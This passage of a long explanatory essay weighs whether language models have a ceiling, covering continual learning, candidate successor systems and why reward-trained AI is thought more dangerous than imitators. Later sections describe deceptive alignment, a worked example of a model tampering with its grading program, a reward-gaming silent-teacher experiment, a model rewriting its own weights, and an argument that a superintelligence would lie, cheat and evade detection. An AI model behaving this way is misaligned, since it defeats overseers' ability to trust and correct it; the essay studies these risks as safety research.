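Another reply is that reinforcement learning may not need many bits, because the model has already acquired most of the abilities it needs in pretraining. If a pretrained model can already approach a type of problem in 1,000 ways and one of them is much the best, picking it out takes only about 10 bits. That would explain how R1-Zero improved so much at mathematics from simple right-or-wrong rewards. But it also suggests a limit, because building a new ability from nothing would take far more bits than choosing among methods the model already has.

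Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it makes systems very good at narrow things. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining gave models breadth because the training text covered everything from Harry Potter stories to particle physics, along with whatever the developers cared about. He predicts that as reinforcement learning takes over, models will improve mainly where their developers train them and will develop unexpected skills less often.

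A year later, the low information rate hasn't slowed progress on checkable tasks, and the time horizons METR measures on them have kept doubling. His prediction about breadth has been more accurate. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours noted in early 2026 that models trained to reason had become much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told them that this had made him expect AGI later, because he had thought skill at mathematics and code might carry over to other tasks. The models' weak judgement in METR's November tests is also consistent with the prediction. Their results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 fit it less well, unless developers had trained them on many similar games.

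Ord gives a good reason to expect uneven progress, but he doesn't show that language models have a ceiling. Developers could train them on more kinds of task, find richer rewards or pay for more computing.

### Scoring *A Bear Case*

Ruthenis, who accepts the whole forecast of a dangerous successor, published his predictions on 5 March 2025. He expected that no known method would lead to AGI, that someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone would die within a year of its discovery. Unlike Byrnes, he also predicted in some detail what language models would and wouldn't do in the meantime.

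| Prediction | Late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Models after GPT-4.5 bring small improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps" | Large gains, though mostly not from pretraining alone | Wrong about the models, untested for pure pretraining |
| FrontierMath probably falls by the end of 2025 | Models saturated its hardest tier in September 2026 | Right, but too early |
| Longer reasoning probably won't solve mathematics | Unsolved, but models handle research-level problems | In doubt |
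| Reinforcement learning won't carry over to work that is hard to check | Models still do badly at judgement | Mostly right so far |
| Trained models fail outside the settings they trained for | OpenAI's agents are very uneven, but Astra learned most of ARC-AGI-3's new games | Mixed |
| Models improve very little at staying on course through complex work | Horizons reached a week, and unaided success on real tasks rose sharply | Wrong |
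| Reports of AI innovation turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Some did and some held up | Wrong as a general rule |
| Models raise productivity mainly as tools | METR heard this from Anthropic's researchers in October | Right so far |
| Rival views lose their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Some doubters moved the other way | Wrong |
| No AGI from the known methods, and a new approach probably in the 2030s | No AGI yet | Too early to score |

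Examples for and against the view that language models can innovate appeared within weeks of each other. First, an apparent AI solution to problem 897 of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős turned out to match one already in print. Then an AI solved problem 728, which the mathematician Terence Tao judged it had done more or less autonomously, and nobody could find an earlier version of the solution.

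He was most wrong about long tasks. In 2025 he thought models were as bad at staying on course as GPT-3.5 had been, and that larger collections of memorised templates only hid this for longer. He dismissed METR's results partly because its test environments were unrealistically clean. That criticism was fair, but it doesn't apply to the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give agents for their own work. The success rate on those tasks, at lengths of four to eight hours, nearly tripled in 2026.

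Ruthenis had adapted his picture of what models can do from Cole Wyeth, who later changed his mind. Wyeth lost a bet after seeing the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, and said he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not. He also noted that language models still hadn't produced very convincing original insights.

Ruthenis's predictions about judgement and autonomy have held up best, and those abilities matter more than test scores to whether language models have a ceiling. One could fairly argue that he was wrong about the speed of progress but may still be right about where it will stop. However, he also wrote that if models solved mathematics, he wouldn't know what to expect and his other predictions might fail. He thought this was unlikely, but it looks much more likely now, and a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a model would come close to meeting his condition.

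### What researchers think about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published the best-known survey on the question in March 2025. It asked researchers how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The question doesn't define a current approach, so a respondent might have meant only that larger pretraining runs wouldn't be enough or, like Byrnes, that adding reinforcement learning wouldn't be enough either. The survey also came before nearly all the progress described above. Repeating it with separate questions about pretraining, training with checkable rewards, and further changes to language models would be much more useful.

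Experts still disagree. Marcus, in his predictions for 2026, wrote that many would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns and that faith in it as a route to AGI had dissipated. The METR team that examined Anthropic hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, according to Zvi, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who follow the models closely have mostly erred by expecting too little. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions that the models will stall, but it is weaker evidence about whether they have a ceiling, because these forecasts were about how fast the models would improve at things they could already partly do.

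## What a successor would do differently

Doubters most often say that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after their main training has ended. Patel and Lambert both treat it as a missing piece. So does Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then left to found Core Automation, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Tworek points out that people have no separate learning mode. Developers, by contrast, adjust a language model's weights (the numbers inside the network) during training and then freeze them before anyone uses it.

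If someone explains a project to a model on Monday and starts a new conversation on Tuesday, the model has no information about the project unless a program saved notes. Within a single conversation, it can use anything in its *context window*, the text it can process at once. Much of the argument about continual learning is over what a model can do with just a long context window and good notes.

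Researchers used to worry mainly about *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a network on a new task ruins its performance on earlier ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the subject, argues that pretraining and size have made this much less severe. In a wider network, the adjustments for different tasks overlap less. Developers also put language models through several different kinds of training in a row, which would hardly work if each one erased the effects of the one before.

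According to the essay, the bigger gap is now in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks but still don't learn a new field as efficiently as you would expect after so much practice.

### Why Byrnes thinks a frozen model can't learn to learn

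People learn continually, and language models imitate people, so one might hope that a good enough imitator would learn continually too. Byrnes argues that it can't. His main example is the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. We can write its learning as

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\,u(\theta_k, e_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ is its weights after $k$ updates, $e_k$ is its latest experience of the game, $u$ is the rule that decides how to change the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Each update starts from the result of the one before, so a million updates form a chain a million steps long. The argument then runs as follows:

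1. Someone records the program as it improves from random play, trains a transformer to predict its moves, and freezes the transformer.
2. The transformer has to carry on from where the recordings stop. A faithful imitation would keep improving, because the real program would have.
3. To predict how the program would play after another million updates, the transformer has to work out what those updates would do to the program's weights.
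4. The transformer's own weights can't change. It would have to represent the other network in its activations, which are the temporary numbers it calculates as it reads, and carry out the updates there.
5. Byrnes thinks no practical transformer can do this on a large scale. Training will find the frozen network that best matches the recordings, and that network will play about as well as the program it watched, without getting any better.

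An ideal imitator could search every possible program for the one that produced the recordings, but no real computer could do this. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run the algorithm itself and let the weights change.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model may be good at imitating a person both before and after a month of studying an established subject, because its training text includes people at both stages. He doubts that it can imitate the month of study in a way that would also work for a subject nobody has written about yet. He imagines sealing a data centre full of geniuses for the equivalent of 100 years. Human geniuses would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but he expects nothing like that from language models with frozen weights, however long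 their context windows. If the data centre were sealed for only a minute, he thinks future models might keep up, since people don't learn much in a minute either.

In another thought experiment, Byrnes imagines developers removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model would fail at tricky problems whose answers weren't in the books. To understand eigenvectors, one first has to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A student's brain changes as she reads, so the early chapters are familiar by the time she reaches the later ones. The model's weights are frozen, so it has to make sense of all the textbooks again each time it produces a token, and it has only a fixed number of layers to do it with.

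Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but there is a partial test. Willison reported in April 2026 that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford had released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* describes showing such models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asking them to write new ones. They wrote some correct programs but did far worse than models trained on web data, which includes code. So a frozen model can pick up something very unlike its training data. But a short program may require only a few new ideas, whereas Byrnes's prediction is about many layers of new ideas, each building on the last.

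### Notes, retraining and reinforcement

One reply is that a model can spread its learning over many passes through its layers by writing down what it has worked out. Those words enter at the first layer on the next pass, so a long enough chain of notes allows any number of steps in sequence. A model that had trouble learning what a matrix is could write an explanation using concepts it had already learned, and build on that.

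Developers could also train a model to take better notes. They would give it a task, let it write notes afterwards, and give it a second task with only those notes to help. If they rewarded success on both tasks together, the model would learn to write down what would be useful later. This needs no new theory, since laboratories already reward models for completing tasks.

Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more textbook material. Textbooks already contain good explanations, and if a model with frozen weights can't make sense of those, it probably won't make sense of its notes either. He imagines a mathematician sending her notes back in time to herself before she had studied the subject. The notes wouldn't save her much work, because she would still need weeks of learning before she could use them.

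The person arguing with him agreed that current models are bad at this but thought reinforcement could improve them a lot. A model might discover explanations that suit it better than any written for people, notice when one isn't working, and try another. That would be slow and messy, but so was the original development of linear algebra. A model also might not need to invent anything so deep to automate AI research, because it already knows the statistics, computer science and engineering that the field uses.

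The two disagree about how much a good explanation can help a model whose weights never change, which is a question for experiments. Some researchers claim to have trained models that, once frozen, can learn from experience within their context windows. Byrnes considers most of this work misleading. Suppose a friend takes 20 attempts to beat the last opponent in a video game, and someone who was watching then does it in two. The watcher has learned how to beat that opponent, but hasn't necessarily become a better learner. A fair test would train the student on recordings that end well before the teacher reached its best, then check whether the student went on to do better than anything in them. Byrnes says none of the papers he has looked at shows this. One commenter offered a counterexample, but later admitted misreading the graph.

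Another commenter built a small network that imitated an algorithm for choosing among slot machines. The training examples lasted 50 plays, but the network kept learning sensibly until the hundredth. So a network can imitate a learning algorithm in a very simple case. But that algorithm only has to track how often each machine has paid out, whereas a large network has billions of weights to update.

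A stronger reply is that the weights don't have to stay frozen. A developer could collect a model's work every few weeks, pick out what was worth learning, and fine-tune the model on it. Something like this already happens between releases. Each new version of ChatGPT has learned from the failures of earlier ones, though no version learned anything while people were using it.

Byrnes accepts that a system which kept retraining itself would be a true continual learner, because its weights would change. He doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights, but when a commenter asked why not, he declined to argue the point and said time would tell. So even if his argument about imitation is right, it rules out only frozen models and doesn't show that regular retraining would fail. One critic who had long agreed with him about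 frozen models now leans towards betting that small changes of this kind will be enough, partly because the more pessimistic view had led to bad predictions.

Others object that the models people use are no longer trained only to imitate. Training with rewards that can be checked lets a model find methods that nobody demonstrated, as R1-Zero did. This weakens any claim that language models can only repeat what people already do. It doesn't answer the point about frozen weights, which Byrnes extends to models trained by reinforcement, because their weights are also fixed after release.

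He also thinks frozen models can do long programming tasks by recombining what they learned in training. He estimates that a person would have to read day and night for about 100 years to get through as much code as one well-known training collection contains. Someone who had done that could finish an eight-hour task by recombining what they already knew. This explanation is plausible for ordinary software, but it would be harder to believe if a model spent months on a project full of ideas absent from its training data and kept getting better at it.

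### Four candidates

Each system that researchers propose would remove a different limitation of today's models, and only some would do without a language model.

| Candidate | What it learns | From what signal | When | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that learn from experience | Better ways of acting | Measured results of its actions | Throughout its working life | Extends or replaces them |
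| Brain-like systems | How the world works, and which situations are good | Errors in its predictions, and reward | Continuously, from the start | Replaces them |
| Language models with changing weights | New facts and skills | Documents, users' reactions or test scores | At intervals after release | Extends them |
| Reasoning in internal states | How to work through a problem without words | Correct answers or worked examples | During training | Extends them |

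### Agents that learn from experience

The best-known proposal is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning. They argue that human data is running out as a source of improvement, because the best of it is nearly used up and it can't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet. A stronger agent needs data that improves as the agent does, and they think it can get this by acting in the world and seeing what happens.

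Such an agent would have one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months, and give advice that helped only later. The agent's reward would come from the results of its actions. In preference tuning, a judge reads a cake recipe and decides whether it looks good. Silver and Sutton would have someone bake the cake and say how it tasted. A judge can't reward a recipe for merits they don't recognize, which limits how far preference tuning can take a model beyond human knowledge.

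They suggest training a second network to turn measurements into a reward that suits the user:

$$r_t = R_\psi(m_t, g)$$

$m_t$ stands for the measurements at time $t$, $g$ is the user's goal, and $\psi$ is the reward network's weights. If the goal is to get fitter, $R_\psi$ might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. Suppose it counts steps too heavily, so the agent's advice leaves the user exhausted. The user complains, the developer's software adjusts $\psi$ to count sleep more, and the agent then learns from the new reward. A little human feedback could guide a lot of learning this way.

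Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. That program can quickly establish whether a proof is correct, but a health assistant may wait months to find out whether its advice worked, and by then many other things will have affected the person's health. Silver and Sutton themselves say that physical experience takes time to gather and that a new drug would still need trials.

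A more ordinary example comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. It uses reinforcement learning on real users' sessions to update its Composer model, sometimes as often as every five hours. Composer therefore learns from actual work and its weights change after release, which are two of the features that Silver and Sutton want. But it is a language model, and each update serves every user at once, so it isn't an individual agent learning from its own continuing experience.

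Silver and Sutton's essay is compatible with either extending language models or replacing them. They think today's technology is a good enough foundation, given the right algorithms, and they allow an agent to use a language model while planning. The companies they have since founded sound more radical. Investors valued Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, at $5 billion in April 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it has since hired three people who worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Investors take the idea seriously, but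 their investment isn't evidence that it works outside games and mathematics.

### Brain-like systems with a world model

Byrnes expects the successor to combine reinforcement learning with a learned world model. LeCun's design also has a world model, but its designers write the objective it pursues. Silver and Sutton describe how a health assistant could use a world model. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, it would predict how each suggestion might change the user's heart rate, sleep and later conversation, and choose the better one. It would then compare its prediction with what happened and correct the model.

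The system also has to learn which situations are worth reaching. A common method, *temporal difference learning*, keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the total future reward to expect from each situation $s$. After every step, it calculates

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the old situation had an estimated value of 5, the new one has a value of 8, there was no immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then $\delta$ is 2.2, so the old situation was better than the system had thought, and it raises its estimate. It doesn't have to wait for the end of a long project to learn something.

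Ord's calculation showed that a model gets little information from finding out only whether a long attempt succeeded. A system with a world model learns from every observation, because it can compare each one with its prediction. This may be the main attraction of the design. Pretraining is so informative for a similar reason, but a language model predicts what people wrote, not the results of its own actions.

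In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict what mattered in chess, Go and Atari games, and to plan with those predictions, without being given the rules. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in Nature that their program Dreamer, which learns by practising inside its own world model, did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Without human examples, it also learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, which requires making a series of tools in the right order.

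These programs learn from scratch, so in principle they are replacements for language models. But they learn one game or task at a time, and a program that can play Minecraft but can't read is far from being able to found a company. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a much better algorithm of the same general type, which nobody has found. A developer could also take a shortcut by using a pretrained language model as part of the world model, since human text contains so much about how the world works. That system would plan the way Byrnes expects the successor to, but it would have been developed from a language model.

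### Language models whose weights keep changing

The most direct way to give a language model lasting knowledge is to keep changing its weights, and facts are the simplest thing to add. Inc. Russia describes a method called Synapse, from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Its developers invented 41 sets of events for the years 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a World Cup, so that no model could have seen the answers. Another language model wrote news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about these events, and the researchers fine-tuned existing models on this material. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 answered 73.7% of questions correctly, compared with 63.3% for one of the best alternative methods. For Google's Gemma 3, the figures were 79.1% and 53.7%.

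The fine-tuned models were especially good at questions that connected several events. They were less good at exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and searching a database worked better for those. Human memory is similarly divided between the hippocampus, which can store an episode after one experience, and the cortex, which learns more slowly from many. A practical system might keep precise details in notes and gradually train the general lessons into its weights.

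In November 2026, two groups went further and had language models edit weights directly, with no training run. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra change 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra was repairing a known fault, which makes the jump less surprising. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* adds that the models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself.

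The other group had a model edit itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a model access to its 27 billion weights, a programming workspace and its marked answers to practice problems. It could test a proposed edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

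That was the best of eight reported sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five of them, and of the three edits it submitted, one gained 4 points and another made no significant difference. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication and noted that three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session also began from the original weights, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could build each improvement on the last, as a continual learner must.

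All these methods extend language models. Companies have been slow to use them widely because it's often unclear what a model should learn from a conversation, and training on everything can damage abilities it already has. Keeping separate weights for each customer is also expensive. These are serious engineering problems, but companies might solve them without a new kind of algorithm.

### Reasoning in internal states

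Today's models reason by writing. To produce each token, a model reduces an internal state of thousands of numbers to one choice from a list, and that choice can carry at most about 16 bits. The next pass starts from that token and the ones before it. A model that reasons in internal states would feed the numbers back in and turn them into words only at the end. Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and they expect systems that learn from experience to find more efficient ones. Reasoning that isn't in words would also be harder for people to read.

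Hao and colleagues at Meta tried this in 2024 with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They first trained it to reason in words and then gradually replaced the words with internal states. On a test of logical planning, the resulting model got 97% of the answers right, compared with 77.5% when reasoning in words. On school mathematics, it got 34%, compared with 43% in words. So the method can help with some kinds of problem, though a result from such a small model is weak evidence of whether it would help a much larger one.

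Internal states also matter to Byrnes's argument, because results from the last layer can return to the first without passing through words. The frozen weights could then hold a rule for learning, and the internal state could hold what the model had learned so far. Byrnes agrees that a network with a large enough internal state could run another learning algorithm inside itself, but he strongly doubts that training would ever find such a network, or that it would run efficiently. A practical drawback is that feeding states back makes a transformer process the positions in a training text in order. Otherwise it can process them all at the same time, which is a large part of why developers could scale it up.

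The internal state disappears when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. So this change would extend what a language model can work out within one conversation, but it wouldn't provide continual learning by itself.

### How to tell an extension from a replacement

Whether a system still needs pretraining on human text would tell outsiders more than what its company calls it, since claiming a "new paradigm" helps raise money. R1-Zero needed pretraining because without it the model would have had no early successes to reinforce. If a company showed that its system reached similar ability without that stage, it would have a replacement. Companies also pay heavily for pretraining data, so if a leading one stopped buying it but kept making progress, that would suggest human text no longer mattered much.

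Continual learning is easier to test for, but most tests don't measure it. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, complains that researchers discuss how smart agents are but rarely measure how much they learn. An evaluator could plot a system's performance each week over six months at an unfamiliar company. If it improved for a few days and then levelled off, it would probably be relying on what it already knew plus some notes. If it was still improving after six months, the evaluator could delete the notes. If its performance then fell to a newcomer's level, it had stored its knowledge in the notes, but if its performance hardly dropped, the system itself had changed.

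Even a system that passed this test might be an extension, because a regularly retrained language model could pass it too. An outsider would still need to find out what the system started from, and the pattern of its abilities would help. A system built on a language model should know something about nearly everything on its first day. One that learned from scratch would probably be very good at a few things and ignorant of the rest, as AlphaZero was.

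The usual indexes of AI progress average over many subjects, so they might miss a successor in its early stages. A system that had learned to hold a simple conversation entirely from its own experience would score far below any chatbot, but it would be much better evidence for Byrnes's forecast than another record score by a language model.

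## Why training on consequences is thought more dangerous than imitation

Language models learned how to behave by copying people, and many safety researchers find this their most reassuring feature. A system that learned everything from its own experience would lack it. The third claim, that the successor is more dangerous, rests mainly on this difference. People who accept this claim think an imitator will mostly do what a person would do, whereas a system trained on the results of its actions will do whatever gets the best results.

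### Why an imitator should be safe

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind make the case for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They note that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then let everyone die. An AI that took over and caused human extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person in both respects. Training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from a person, so this failure should become less likely as imitators improve. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts it must explain very carefully how it would happen.

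The argument is only about extinction. An imitator could still lie or commit fraud, since people do both. The argument also works best for a single imitator in a kind of situation people have faced before. No person has ever been one of a million fast copies working together, so human history is a weaker guide to what such copies would do.

### Two stories about a hidden planner

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would still be dangerous. Most of these arguments involve a *subagent*, a part of the network that pursues its own goal and takes control of what the network does.

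Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested one such story in 2008. Predicting people very well may require choosing what to think about, and some part of the network would have to make those choices with accurate prediction as its goal. Because more power helps with almost any goal, that part might try to take over the world so that it could use all the world's resources to make a better prediction.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner needs a model of what its actions do, and that two models would fit the attention director's experience. In the simpler one, its choices affect only the current calculation, which ends when the network outputs a prediction. In the other, its choices also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Until now, none of its choices has visibly affected anything outside the calculation before the calculation finished. The more complicated model therefore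 explains nothing extra, and a good learner would prefer the simpler one. The attention director may know a great deal about the Earth, because that knowledge helps it predict the people who live there, but it would need an additional theory about how its own choices change things there, and it would have no evidence for one.

This is a good reply for a network that learns only from a fixed collection of text. Predicting the next word is also a very short-term goal, and taking over the world would be a slow way to achieve it. However, the reply depends on the planner never having seen its choices affect the outside world.

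The other story, *deceptive alignment*, comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Here the subagent has an unrelated goal and works out that it is in training. It imitates people well so that training won't change its goal, then pursues that goal after release.

Cohen and Hutter have two replies. First, they argue, such a subagent would need very particular beliefs, such as that its world will continue after the present calculation and that someone will later release it. Training selects only for accurate predictions, and a subagent without those beliefs could predict just as accurately. Second, the subagent couldn't protect itself from being trained away. To imitate people during training, the network must have some part that works out what a person would do, and the subagent only has to approve that part's answer every time. Since this takes no intelligence, training should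 replace the subagent with something simpler or put its share of the network to better use.

Cohen and Hutter's point about beliefs is stronger than their argument about self-protection, which they accept isn't conclusive. A part of a network that does nothing useful might survive for a long time if it hardly affects the predictions. They add that the self-protection argument is harder to make for designs that use the same numbers in several parts of the network. They also note that Hubinger's team argued only that deception could happen, and that the team's examples were about reinforcement learning. Even if both replies succeed, they defend only imitators and don't change the original argument about reinforcement learning.

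*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* contrasts imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. Cohen and Hutter consider such agents a serious extinction risk and want regulators to treat the two differently. The paper doesn't discuss fine-tuned models, although nearly every language model that people use is one. A model that has had both kinds of training falls somewhere between imitators and these agents.

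Both of their rebuttals get weaker when training rewards results. Suppose an agent learns by running programs and using websites. Its outputs have visible effects outside the calculation, and its reward depends on those effects, so its experience favours the model in which its actions change the world. A part of the network that plans would also help to earn the reward, so training would strengthen it instead of gradually removing it.

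### How a reward changes an imitator

Developers who fine-tune a pretrained model often penalise it for moving too far from what it would have done before. Reinforcement learning then has to balance the reward against the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard objective, which for a single prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

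where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the pretrained model would produce the answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability after fine-tuning, and $R(y)$ is the reward. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model has moved. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

To find the best $\pi$, imagine making one answer slightly more likely at the expense of the others. This earns more reward if the answer is a good one, but the penalty rises as the answer's probability climbs above its original level. At the optimum, the gain and the cost balance for every answer, which happens when

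$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's probability under the imitation-trained model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the pull towards imitation.

Suppose a programming task is so hard that every honest attempt scores 0, but a model can score 1 by tampering with the program that marks its work. People very rarely do this, and the pretrained model would do it one time in a million.

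| $\beta$ | Factor favouring tampering, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Chance of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

When the penalty $\beta$ is halved from 0.1 to 0.05, the model goes from tampering occasionally to tampering almost every time. It tampers half the time when $\beta$ is about 0.072. A developer who lowered the penalty in small steps to get better scores might see little tampering until shortly before that point.

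The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. A model that tampers once in a million attempts, and makes 16 attempts at each question, would tamper about once in 62,500 questions, so training would seldom have a chance to reinforce the behavior. But the model might learn to tamper in stages if milder forms of tampering also earned some reward. Tampering has an advantage only because the reward is wrong. If the marking program detected tampering and scored it 0, its probability under the formula would stay at one in a million.

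Under the penalty, an action that the pretrained model would never take keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. This is the penalty's main attraction as a safety measure, but a real language model gives almost every continuation some small probability.

### Why a good imitator can be a poor anchor

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) describes a deeper problem with the penalty. An agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a 1% chance. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time matches the imitator, so it incurs no penalty for doing something the person would never do.

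A careful imitator has to remain unsure how the person it imitates would act, especially in new situations. Suppose it learns from records of Ann, an assistant who has always worked in a place where it never snows. One theory is that Ann will go on behaving as she has. Another is that she will do so only until it snows, and then do whatever earns the most reward. The records fit both theories equally well, so the imitator can prefer the first only because it is simpler. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that halves the weight it gives a theory for every extra bit needed to write the theory as a program. If the clause about snow took 20 bits, the second theory would have about a millionth of the first one's weight.

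A reward-seeking agent could therefore behave normally until it snowed, then switch to pursuing reward. It would incur the penalty for making a one-in-a-million theory come true only once, because after the switch it would be doing exactly what that theory predicts. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy like this always exists for an ideal imitator. The size of the penalty depends on how simple the new event and the reward are to describe, not on how safely the person behaved or how long the agent goes on acting.

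More data from Ann would help very little. It would rule out switches at events that have now happened, but not at events that are still new, and the simplest new event gets more complicated extraordinarily slowly as the records grow. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous amounts of driving data.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model from Mistral. Mixtral played a student, and an agent built from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more cheerful. It had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, measured in nats. A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always do something that Mixtral would do about once in 22,000 conversations, and 20 nats is enough for something Mixtral would do about once in 485 million.

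The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The program that scored the replies counted an empty one as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish the silence, and continuing the silence then used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats it managed this less consistently. A separate language model compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral a better teacher than the 20-nat agent about 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence.

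A silent teacher isn't dangerous, and the experiment didn't test the whole theory. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to how well it earned reward, and the proof concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody could build. But the result shows that a fairly small budget can allow a large and lasting change in behaviour. Developers who look at the average departure per word could miss this change, because that average shrinks as a conversation gets longer, even if the silence continues.

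Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which would give each action the lowest probability that any credible theory gives it. If one credible theory implied that the person being imitated would never do something, the imitator would give that action zero probability, and no reward could raise it. If the theories disagreed so much that no action was acceptable, the imitator would ask a person for help. Bengio's later Scientist AI similarly becomes more careful when its theories disagree. But nobody knows how to run such an imitator efficiently, and the team says that staying this close to human behaviour could limit how capable an AI becomes.

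### Byrnes's case that ruthlessness is the default

These penalties assume that there is an imitator to stay close to. Byrnes expects the successor to have none. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that it would lie, cheat and kill whenever this served its goals, unless someone invented a way to prevent it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

Byrnes asks how an AI could do something as impressive as building up an innovative company over several years. Random actions would never achieve this, so the AI must have some way to find the right ones. He thinks that in practice it must either imitate skilled people or be a consequentialist, choosing actions for their results. Since he doubts that imitation can go far beyond what people already know, he expects superintelligence to need the full power of consequentialism.

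In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that people imitate each other in a completely different way from language models. When a language model learns in pretraining that a certain word comes next, it thereby learns to output that word. A person who hears someone speak learns to expect certain sounds, which is different from moving their own mouth. People copy others only when they want to. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up than if someone you despise does.

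Byrnes uses the example of a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream, to illustrate how a reward-driven system would see people. An observer with no social feelings would learn from Ahmed that queuing leads to ice cream. This would be useful if the observer already liked ice cream, but nothing about Ahmed would make the observer want what he wants or care whether he gets it. Such a system could still understand people very well. Byrnes compares it to a hunter, who thinks about an animal's desires in order to kill it.

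The successor's own goals would come from its reward function, which its programmers would write in code. Byrnes therefore expects a return of *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their intent. One old program learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. A more capable consequentialist would find more harmful loopholes. If it were rewarded for making a person happy, it might forcibly drug them. Penalizing it for lying would teach it to avoid getting caught.

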